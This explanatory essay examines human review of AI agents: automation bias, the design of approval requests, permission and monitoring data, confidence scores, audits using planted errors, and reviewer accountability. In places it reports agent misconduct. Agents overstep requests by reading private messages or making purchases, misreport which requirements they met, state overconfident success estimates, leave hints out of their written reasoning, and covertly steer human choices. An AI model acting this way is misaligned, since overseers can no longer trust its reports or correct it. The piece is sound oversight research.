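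Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". In a further experiment with 450 people, half were paid 20 cents for each right answer and told immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rejection rate for wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. People can check more carefully when they have a reason to, but even then they accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Few reviewers at work get such quick feedback. The clerk who approved the 480-dollar refund might not learn about the fraud until the real customer complained weeks later.

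People might sensibly follow a chatbot because chatbots are usually right. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi tried to rule out this explanation by choosing questions that their model usually got wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. Accuracy was 27% among people without the model and 9% among those with it, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying for correct answers raised accuracy among those with the model only to 16%. The explanation is still somewhat plausible, since participants may have known from experience that chatbots do well on most questions without knowing that film details are an exception.

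Many people in these experiments deferred to the system even though they had little or no experience with it on the task. They may already have trusted AI in general. A retailer therefore can't count on its clerks to be careful with a new agent just because they have little experience with it.

An explanation attached to a recommendation can make matters better or worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers also measured two things that the average conceals:

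- When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time.
- When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

So the physicians were fairly good overall at judging the model's answers. But when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions might account for part of the difference. The result is still a reason to be careful about what evidence an approval screen shows. The photograph of a broken coffee machine seems to support the refund, but it doesn't show who owns the bank account.

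A model's writing style may also affect how much users trust it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. IMDA's warning about human-like design has less experimental support than its warning about over-trust.

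### Experts who mostly resist

Other medical studies found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a crossover trial of a lung pathology system, recorded only 12 clear cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction in 5,264 observations.

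Much of the contrast with the mammogram study comes from how researchers count harmful adoptions. The lung system was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, so the 12 harmful adoptions were 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the wrong predictions. Even 10% is far better than the radiologists managed in the mammogram study. In the tumour study, the experts also corrected 29 of their own errors by following good advice, but on this measure the AI still did slightly more harm than good, despite the low percentage.

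Doctors in ordinary practice may also judge more independently of AI than people in experiments do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' clinical notes with and without a chatbot's help before the consultation, and found no sign that the specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments. The comparison could not show how they would respond if the chatbot made a persuasive mistake.

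These findings fit the view that specialists often catch bad advice when the work is familiar and the evidence is in front of them, and count against the broader claim that people accept whatever a machine proposes. A refund clerk with half a minute per request has fewer of the specialists' advantages.

### Approving what an agent does

In most of these experiments, people asked for advice and then gave their own answer. Someone reviewing an agent has a simpler choice, and letting the agent continue is usually easiest. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

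Participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Another group first set rules for types of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group received about 11 prompts instead of 18, so fatigue is unlikely to explain its higher approval rate. The experiment can't establish the cause, because the designs differed in several ways at once. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

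Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Access to private messages is a better test. Twelve of the 34 people who reviewed everything approved it, as did 17 of the 23 who saw the request because of an "ask" rule.

The largest body of data on real approvals comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not prove that users approve requests without reviewing them, because 97% would be the ideal rate if 3% of requests were bad and users rejected exactly those.

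To find out what users miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Alert fatigue would produce this decline, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

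But fatigue cannot be the main cause, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

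Many actions never reach a reviewer. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users approve hundreds of later actions with a single decision. Whether that is careless depends on what else they do to supervise the agent.

### Telling monitoring from neglect

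Experienced users of Claude Code approve more in advance but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to interrupting around 9%.

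Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A beginner who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent work and intervenes when something goes wrong. The Singapore Consensus similarly describes oversight as changing form rather than disappearing. Experienced users may be using their attention sensibly. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so they seem to think harder about decisions that shape the whole task. But they may reject a plan only because they wanted a different feature.

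The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that experienced users grant agents much more freedom without intervening much more often. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Anthropic also may not have observed people changing their habits, since users who reach 750 sessions may have differed from others at the start.

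Two engineers could each let an agent work without approvals and interrupt it 60 times in a month. If each agent makes 20 serious mistakes, one engineer might stop 15 before they do damage, while the other stops two because she mostly interrupts when the agent is slow. Only the first engineer is monitoring effectively, even though both interrupt equally often.

To tell such users apart, a researcher would need to know how many serious mistakes the agent made, what share the user stopped, and whether the user acted in time. Timing is especially important for irreversible actions. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command can delete a folder in far less, so an engineer who relies on interrupting must either be watching or have blocked such commands beforehand. It would also help to know whether users interrupt more when the stakes are higher and still require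 approval for the most dangerous actions. Anthropic's February study reports how often experienced users interrupt, but not how many serious mistakes they prevent.

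## How to make approvals effective and check them

A careful reviewer and a careless one can leave similar records, so a company has to design approval requests that people can judge, and then test whether they judge them well. In version 1.0 of the framework, IMDA told organisations to train reviewers and audit human oversight regularly. It did not explain what an audit should measure, but version 1.5 is more specific.

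| Subject | Version 1.0 | Added in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a request | Short, clear and in context, without long logs or raw data | A clear statement of the risk, and useful data such as a confidence score |
| Reviewer's response | Approve or reject simple actions; edit complex plans | Written justification for high-risk actions |
| Threats to judgement | Alert fatigue and automation bias | Human-like design |
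| Training | Common failure modes, such as inconsistent reasoning or outdated policies | Agents' limitations, with a warning that a model's stated reasoning may not explain its actions |
| Expertise | No advice | Enough domain knowledge to evaluate the agent's actions |
| Audits | Regular, with no method | Override rates, response times and a search for reviewers with unusual decision patterns |
| Automated monitoring | Alerts, detection of unusual behaviour, agents that monitor other agents | Monitoring at several layers, permanent logs, refusal by default when approval systems fail |

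The audit measures are the biggest change. Under version 1.0, a company could have audited its reviewers using only their own reports of whether they were paying attention.

### What a request should contain

Take the 480-dollar refund to a bank account that a fraudster had added that morning. The request mentioned the new account in the fourth of five fields, below the photograph of the broken coffee machine. A request that followed IMDA's advice might look like this:

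| Field | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay 480 dollars to a bank account added today |
| Risk | The new account may belong to a fraudster, and the retailer cannot recall the payment |
| Checked | Order, price and delivery date match the retailer's records |
| Not checked | Whether the customer added the account |
| Choices | Refund the original card, pay the new account, or refuse |

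This version is hardly longer than the original, but the clerk no longer needs to know that new bank details are a common sign of fraud. The payment system should fill in the risk field by a fixed rule, because an agent that overlooked the fraud would probably leave out the warning too. The rule should flag requests selectively, because clerks would soon stop reading the warnings if every request carried one.

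The retailer should be just as careful about who writes the options. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option. The people they advised chose it 86% of the time.

Some approval requests need a plain-language explanation before people can judge them. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands this way, including their side effects. This helps an engineer who could read the command with some effort, but someone who cannot read it at all has no way to tell whether the explanation is accurate.

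IMDA also suggests matching the reviewer's response to the action. A yes or no is enough when the agent asks to open a database. When the agent proposes a plan, editing it may work better. For example, if the retailer's agent planned to email 3,000 customers about a faulty kettle, a manager could remove the 200 who had already received refunds. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects them.

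A written justification is meant to make the reviewer stop and think, and there is some evidence that this works. *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of how people delegate questions to a computer, cites earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to engage with an explanation before deciding. But a busy clerk can write "valid claim, photo attached" without thinking, because the agent has already written it for her. A specific question is harder to answer automatically. The retailer could ask the clerk which account it paid last time, so that she has to open the customer's record.

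### Whether explanations improve judgement

Many agents explain their proposals. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people judge AI answers, using five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics questions, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers chose questions that participants could follow but usually not solve, which put them in roughly the same position as a clerk reviewing an agent that has read more documents than she has.

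| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. One-sided arguments did make people accept more wrong answers. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people who saw it judged as accurately overall as those who saw both sides.

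The last column matters most for an approval checkpoint because it shows how many bad proposals get through. Arguments on both sides did best there, but they improved on the answer alone by only about seven answers in 100, and people still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Seeing both arguments may also make people who know the subject doubt what they know. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with both arguments, although the researchers had recruited people who would rarely know the answer immediately.

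Other experiments found less benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at judging which ones to rely on. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate in the experiment, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer, so a poor reviewer can also do harm by rejecting too many correct answers.

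Some results are more favourable. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, which improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This would be less reassuring if nearly all the explanations were correct, since people who simply followed them would also have improved. A more useful clue comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. Specific evidence gives a reviewer something to check, beyond judging how convincing a general argument is.

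### Checking what an agent did

An agent's work is harder to check than a single answer because it may involve dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants found the agent's step-by-step record long and tiresome, and missed small errors that changed the result.

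The second study compared shorter displays. When the agent's result was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants who missed an error often said that the process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

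For the third study, the researchers built a fuller display around the list, with links to the evidence and a green tick beside each completed requirement. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed one. The ticks may have contributed, because they came from the agent's account and appeared even when the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement.

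The retailer's "checked" field could mislead a clerk in the same way. It should draw on the order database and the payment system, not on the agent's report that it consulted them. For agents that work on a screen, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests showing the user what happened through screenshots or short video replays. The "not checked" field is worth keeping because participants in the browser studies particularly valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find.

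### Confidence scores

The fraudulent refund reached the clerk with a confidence score of 96%. Such a score can help only if it is higher for good proposals than for bad ones and the reviewer knows how much weight to give it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the first condition on 100 programming tasks. Three models attempted the tasks, and each then estimated the chance that a finished solution was correct. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks but estimated 77% on average. OpenAI's model succeeded on 35% and estimated 73%, and Anthropic's succeeded on 27% and estimated 61%. The estimates were nearly as high for failures as for successes, so a reviewer could not have corrected them by subtracting a fixed number of points. Newer models have replaced all three and may estimate more accurately, but a deployer would have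 to test that on its own tasks.

People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score if it misleads consistently. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 87% in the last ten. Among participants whose AI was more often right when its confidence was *low*, 44% never adjusted properly.

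Participants learned immediately after each round whether they had been right, and the scores contained enough information for an ideal judge to reach 97% accuracy. A refund clerk has neither advantage and may hear about a fraud weeks later or never. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar results. Confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted without improving their decisions, and hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without making them more accurate.

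A measured failure rate would be more useful than the agent's assessment of its own reliability. If 30 of the last 200 refunds to newly added accounts turned out to be fraudulent, the request could give the clerk that figure.

### Why stated reasons may be incomplete

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. IMDA warns against treating this reasoning as a record of why the agent chose an action, and cites Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

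The Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning reached the answer by another route and left out the hint.

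The refund agent might similarly approve a doubtful claim because the customer threatened to post a bad review. Its stated reasoning could be only that the kettle was broken and the claim was within 30 days. If both statements were true, a clerk who checked them would find nothing wrong.

Readers are also poor at recognising a genuine account. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the model's own reasoning and for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a second model had written afterwards. Users of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out further details.

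Written reasoning can still help to diagnose a fault. Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the application didn't need. According to IMDA, the agent's reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or treated all available information as required. The testers could check this explanation by changing the agent's instructions and running the test again, which a clerk deciding on one payment can't do.

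### What reviewers need to know

If the agent's own account is unreliable, reviewers need enough knowledge to check its work independently. IMDA asks for expertise in the subject and training in how agents fail. A subject expert may still need that training. For example, an experienced bookkeeper may never have seen an agent consistently apply last year's returns policy instead of the current one.

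Reviewers need more than general caution. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with silent defects. They often missed the defects while feeling very confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them or misread the evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some experienced developers took a similar shortcut, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

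Training should therefore pair each known failure with a check that would expose it. The clerk can catch an outdated returns policy by comparing its date with the current policy's, and a duplicate refund by looking at earlier payments on the order. Examples of real failures probably also help. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it could happen. However, the study recorded how noticeable people thought the failures were, which may differ from how often they would catch them.

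X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains its customers' staff on its agents' specific weaknesses. The agents may misread unusual careers, and their evaluations are less certain when a candidate has little recorded history. Interview agents may miss a candidate's communication style or the finer points of a profession. Recruiters also see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and can override the agents' recommendations.

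Suppose an applicant for an accounting job ran a family restaurant for ten years before qualifying, and the agent ranks her 140th out of 200. A recruiter who knows that the agent can misjudge unusual careers could correct the ranking, but only after reading that far down the list. Recruiters at the shortlisting checkpoint should therefore review the top 20 and a sample of low-ranked candidates, particularly those with unusual careers.

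X0PA can also use recruiters' overrides to refine the system, but it should first check that the overrides are right. If recruiters tend to reject older applicants, the system may learn to do the same. X0PA does not report how often recruiters override its agents or how often those overrides are right.

### How GovTech reduced the number of requests

GovTech's sandboxes are meant to save reviewers' attention, which is limited even when they are well trained. The agency introduced the coding agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, it limited them to its own employees and to non-critical systems with less sensitive data. It also blocked connections to outside tools through MCP servers.

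For the second phase, GovTech gave developers the option of using sandboxes enforced by the operating system. A mistaken command may damage files in the sandbox, but the operating system stops it from reaching the rest of the machine. Developers can then concentrate on requests that would affect anything outside the sandbox and on reviewing the finished code before release.

The main advantage of this approach is that it relies less on human judgement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them. But people who get fewer requests do not necessarily think more about each one. In Yan's experiment with simulated travel and email tasks, people who received fewer prompts approved a larger share of the actions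 they had not requested. GovTech has not published how many requests the sandboxes removed or whether developers judged the remaining ones better.

A sandbox would help the retailer only with preparatory work, such as letting the refund agent test calculations on a copy of the order database. An actual refund has to leave the sandbox to reach the customer. For payments, the retailer could limit how long each clerk reviews without a break. European Union rules let airport baggage screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time.

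### What override rates and response times show

IMDA suggests auditing reviewers by their override rate, which is the share of an agent's actions they reject or change, and by their response time. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

Suppose two clerks, Aisha and Ben, each review 1,000 refund requests, of which 10 are wrong.

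| | Aisha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests rejected | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sound requests rejected | 10 of 990 | 18 of 990 |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Errors caught | 90% | 10% |
| Rejections that were correct | 47% | 5% |

Aisha and Ben have identical override rates. If each wrong request they let through costs the retailer 480 dollars, Aisha's one mistake loses 480 dollars and Ben's nine lose 4,320 dollars. Ben also delays refunds for 18 customers who deserved them. He could produce much the same record by rejecting about every fiftieth request without reading any.

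The override rate also depends on how often the agent is wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject 1% of these requests. If the retailer improved the agent so that only two in 1,000 were wrong, her override rate would fall to 0.2%, and she might appear to have stopped paying attention. Edits make the rate harder to interpret, because correcting a spelling in a customer's letter counts as an override just as stopping a fraud does. Setting a minimum override rate would make the measure useless, since clerks could meet it by rejecting good requests.

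Response time has similar weaknesses. Aisha may be fast because she knows where to look, while Ben's times are long because he leaves requests open as he drinks his coffee. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, persuasive explanations made people take longer without improving their decisions. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can open an order and compare two bank accounts in two seconds. It would also help to know whether a clerk spends longer on a 5,000-dollar refund than on a 120-dollar one.

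In version 1.5, IMDA adds a search for "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. This could reveal a clerk who approves everything from one customer, or whose account somebody else is using. The search works badly if the norm is poor, because on a team where eleven of twelve people approve without reading, it would flag the one who reads. Managers should allow for some clerks receiving harder cases, then treat an unusual pattern as a reason to look at the decisions.

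A supervisor could quickly see the difference between Aisha's and Ben's decisions by rechecking the 19 requests each of them rejected. Nine of Aisha's would contain real errors, compared with one of Ben's. But another clerk might correctly reject one request and miss the other nine errors, and a supervisor who rechecked only her rejections would find nothing wrong.

The supervisor has to recheck approvals to find missed errors, which takes much longer. Ben approved 981 requests, nine of them wrongly. A random sample of 100 would miss all nine about 38% of the time, and rechecking all 981 would mean repeating Ben's work.

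### Planted errors

The retailer can solve this problem by planting errors, so that it knows in advance which requests are wrong. Suppose it mixes 20 false requests into each clerk's queue over several months, some with a suspicious bank account, others with an inflated price or a refund already paid. At their usual rates, Aisha would catch about 18 and Ben about two. Chance would rarely hide such a large difference, since there is about a 99% probability that Aisha would catch at least 15, and about the same probability that Ben would catch at most five.

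Airports have used this method for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited item into the image of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that screeners get a message when they have found or missed a false item. Screeners seldom see real weapons, just as refund clerks seldom see refunds they should reject, so both would otherwise get almost no feedback. People are also worse at spotting things they seldom see.

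Regulators in some fields require such tests. QinetiQ, a contractor that supplies the service, says on its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that the tests are part of the UK's regulated screening of cabin baggage. In the United States, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the Transportation Security Administration projects false weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but has not disclosed.

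In the airport tests, some projected images look unrealistic and some items are much harder to see than others, so a low score may reflect bad luck with the images. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend combining data before assessing individuals. Twenty tests are enough to tell Aisha from Ben, but would not reliably distinguish a clerk who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 80%.

Pistillo and colleagues note that tests probably overstate real performance, because reviewers act differently when they suspect a test. Twenty planted errors would also raise the share of wrong requests from 1% to about 3%, which may keep clerks more alert. The retailer benefits from any extra alertness while the tests continue, but it should not assume that a team without tests would do as well.

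The payment system must block every planted refund, even when a clerk approves it. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when, and should learn the result straight away. Disciplining staff for the first few misses would encourage them to reject anything unusual, so the retailer should count false alarms too.

IMDA does not list planted errors among its audit methods, and they appear to be uncommon for AI agents. Anthropic tested paid users of its coding agent with dangerous commands, as described earlier. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the employees who review alerts about AI companies' internal agents. OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work.

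### Automated monitoring

Aisha can only catch errors that reach her. IMDA recommends three forms of automated monitoring for the rest. Fixed thresholds trigger an alert when, for instance, an agent repeatedly tries to open a forbidden file. Statistical methods look for unusual behaviour, such as the sudden fall in the average refund that the faulty price service caused. Agents can also monitor other agents.

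Cyber Sierra's agent completes security questionnaires, and a second language model checks each answer against the evidence and looks for invented claims. The agent revises any answer that fails, and the system stops the agent after three failed attempts.

The company's instructions to such a monitor affect its ratings. Kaddour and colleagues describe a faulty one-line change to a library website's software that a reviewing agent rated 85% likely to be correct. When told to look for faults, the agent found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and lowered its estimate to 25%. Across the three models, this instruction cut the share of failures that agents confidently rated as successes from 72% to 45%. However, it cost about twice as much, and it lowered the scores that OpenAI's model gave to good and bad work equally, so it did not help that model tell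 them apart.

A monitor could also look for decisions that the agent never mentioned, since an approval request covers only what somebody thought to include. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find these decisions and point the user to the evidence. They include assumptions the agent made when its instructions were incomplete.

A second model may make the same mistakes as the first. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models from three companies to predict success before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A monitor can also miss an error because it relies on the same information as the agent. If the refund agent and its monitor both consult the faulty price service, both will accept 40 dollars for the kettle. Checking the price against an independent record, such as the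 customer's receipt, would help more than adding a third agent.

Someone must still judge the alerts. If the retailer's agent takes 8,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, it produces about 80 false alarms. If four actions are seriously wrong and the monitor flags them all, only about one alert in 20 is real. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each takes seven hours, and the reviewer is as likely to tire as the clerk approving refunds.

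At the largest scale, people review very little of what agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these records, and people then review around 50. At that rate, an incident that produced 5,000 alerts needing human review would take nearly two years to clear, although a company would presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

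Delay is a problem even when the monitor works. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A refund agent handling 2,000 requests a day around the clock would process about 200 in that time. IMDA suggests responding to serious alerts by halting the agent until a person has assessed the problem, and leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review. For the retailer, this would mean that some false alarms delay honest customers' refunds.

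The retailer can plant errors to test this whole arrangement as well as individual clerks. If the monitor flags 80% of the planted errors and the person reading the alerts stops half of those, only 40% are stopped, even though the retailer might describe every action as monitored.

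## Whether approval makes the reviewer answerable

Planted errors measure how well reviewers judge requests in general, but after a real accident, a company must decide whether the person who clicked "approve" should answer for the result. IMDA states that human overseers remain accountable along with the organisation, but does not specify when or for how much. Approval alone cannot settle this, because people also approve requests when they have misunderstood them or have no real alternative.

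### Four conditions

It seems fair to hold a reviewer answerable for the outcome of an approval if she met four conditions when she gave it:

- **Knowledge.** She knew what the agent would do, including any side effects, or could have found out with ordinary care.
- **Competence.** She had the skill to tell a good proposal from a bad one.
- **Time.** She could give the request as long as it needed.
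- **Power to refuse.** Her refusal would have stopped the action, and her employer would not have punished a reasonable one.

A commentary in FedScoop similarly warns that a reviewer can satisfy a formal requirement for human involvement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. The words "ordinary care" matter because a clerk can also lack knowledge by choosing to approve requests without reading them.

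An experiment on supervising drones supports the condition about refusal. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a support system determined whether six, four, two or one of them could be selected. People with a single selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference.

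All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues regard this option as a pseudo-choice. An approval screen offers a similar pseudo-choice if the agent just resends any request the reviewer refuses. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. People with only one option made the best decisions, but the simulated system always left the right action available, and a real system would not always do so.

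### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set a stricter standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and argued that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options to control anything. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

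Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and would act differently if those reasons were different. One of their examples is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A database agent might likewise do well in tests by removing duplicate records, without responding to the reason for keeping any records, which is that customers may need them.

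Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where no one understands both. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, a firm that sells a coding agent may know that the agent's summaries leave things out and expect customers to check. The customers' engineers know that their names are on the approvals but believe that the summaries are complete.

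This standard is stricter than the four conditions because it applies to the whole system. A reviewer could judge every request well while the agent did harm between requests. It is also more lenient in one way, because it does not require anyone to approve an action just before it happens. People can stay in control by choosing carefully where to use a system, provided the system responds to their reasons.

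Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for choosing to drink. A pilot should check beforehand whether the cockpit systems will let him do his job. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent. If he was not at fault, responsibility may lie with the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

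### The 200th request

An engineer at the retailer supervises a coding agent that maintains the customer database. Late one afternoon, the agent sends her its 200th approval request of the day, to remove 3,000 duplicate accounts. The summary doesn't mention that removing an account also deletes every order and warranty record attached to it. She approves the request. The latest backup is a month old, so the retailer permanently loses a month of those customers' records.

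She did not know about the side effect. It is less clear whether she could have found out with ordinary care. She had access to the database settings, but a request to remove duplicates sounds harmless, so she had no particular reason to look. If she knew that earlier summaries had left out side effects, she should have checked.

The reviewer was probably competent, since a trained engineer knows that deleting one record can delete others. Her competence counts slightly against her, because a less experienced reviewer would not have known what to look for.

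Reviewing 200 requests in an eight-hour day leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each, even if she does nothing else. If checking a deletion properly takes ten minutes, she could check only 48 a day. But she didn't need to check all 200 so thoroughly. Deleting live customer data deserves more attention than editing a test file, and she might have set this request aside for a closer check. But a tired reviewer may well miss the difference, as most people did in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

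The screen had a "refuse" button. The reviewer had real power to refuse if she could pause the agent and ask a colleague to look, but much less if other teams were waiting and her manager judged her by the length of the queue.

On these facts, the retailer should not hold her answerable for the lost data. She lacked knowledge, through little fault of her own, and had too little time to learn more. She should still explain what she saw and did, since nobody else can. She would be answerable if the summary had mentioned the 41,000 linked records and this had been her tenth request of the day.

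It might also change if she had noticed at noon that she was no longer reading the requests and had carried on anyway. She would be answerable for that decision, much as the driver is for drinking. But if she had told her manager that she couldn't review so many, and the manager had told her to continue, the manager would be more answerable than she would.

### What the framework would ask of each party

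IMDA would ask fairly little of the engineer beyond a user's general duties and perhaps a written justification for such a risky deletion. Its guidance does not mention a right to stop reviewing when requests come too fast, so the retailer would have to add one.

The product team has more to explain. IMDA asks for short requests that make the risk clear, and this request was short but did not make the risk clear. When Tencent's coding agent proposes a command to back up a database, it includes an explanation that the command will not modify the original. A similar line about linked records would have given the engineer the fact she needed. The team also gave its agent permission to delete live data, although IMDA advises against write access to tables in sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it.

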